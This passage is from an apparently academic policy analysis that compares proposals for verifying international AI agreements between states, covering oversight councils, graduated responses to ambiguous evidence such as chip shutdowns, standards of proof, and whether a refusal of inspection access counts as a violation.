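Scher and colleagues would put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members and a technical body to coordinate verification. Both countries would also collect their own evidence, and each would have to be able to verify compliance to its own satisfaction. This design is realistic about the two countries' power, but it protects weakly against false accusations. The council would have no other members to outvote the accuser and the accused, as the test ban's 51-member council does. Each country would in practice be its own judge, like the American government during the dispute over Soviet yields.

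Baker and colleagues leave open who should do the verifying but set out what to do about ambiguous evidence, in order of severity:

1. ask for clarification;
2. investigate a particular site, activity or group of employees;
3. use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows;
4. demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation;
5. impose a partial penalty.

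The early steps resemble the IAEA's and take little effort, so weak evidence can justify them. The last two could seriously harm an innocent company, yet the list includes no standard of proof for either. Baker and colleagues mention 90 percent confidence that a state is complying as an example of what a verifier might consider sufficient. A monitor who was only 80 percent confident of compliance would have reason to investigate but would not have proof of a violation.

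Other proposals leave much of this open. Wasil and colleagues leave an institution's powers and the handling of possible violations to future work. Koopmanschap and Barten do not discuss who would run the system, what would trigger a response or how states would resolve disputes. Harack and colleagues treat the required level of certainty and the choice of institution as political decisions.

Refused access may be easier to judge than a technical anomaly. North Korea's refusal of an inspection in 1993 was itself a breach, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could likewise define failure to cooperate as a procedural violation. This would work if the agreement stated clearly what access each side owed. Baker and colleagues also suggest presuming that a state refusing access has broken the substantive rules, and Shavit calls refusal an indication of guilt. This inference is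 weaker, because a government may refuse to protect military secrets or a company's model weights.
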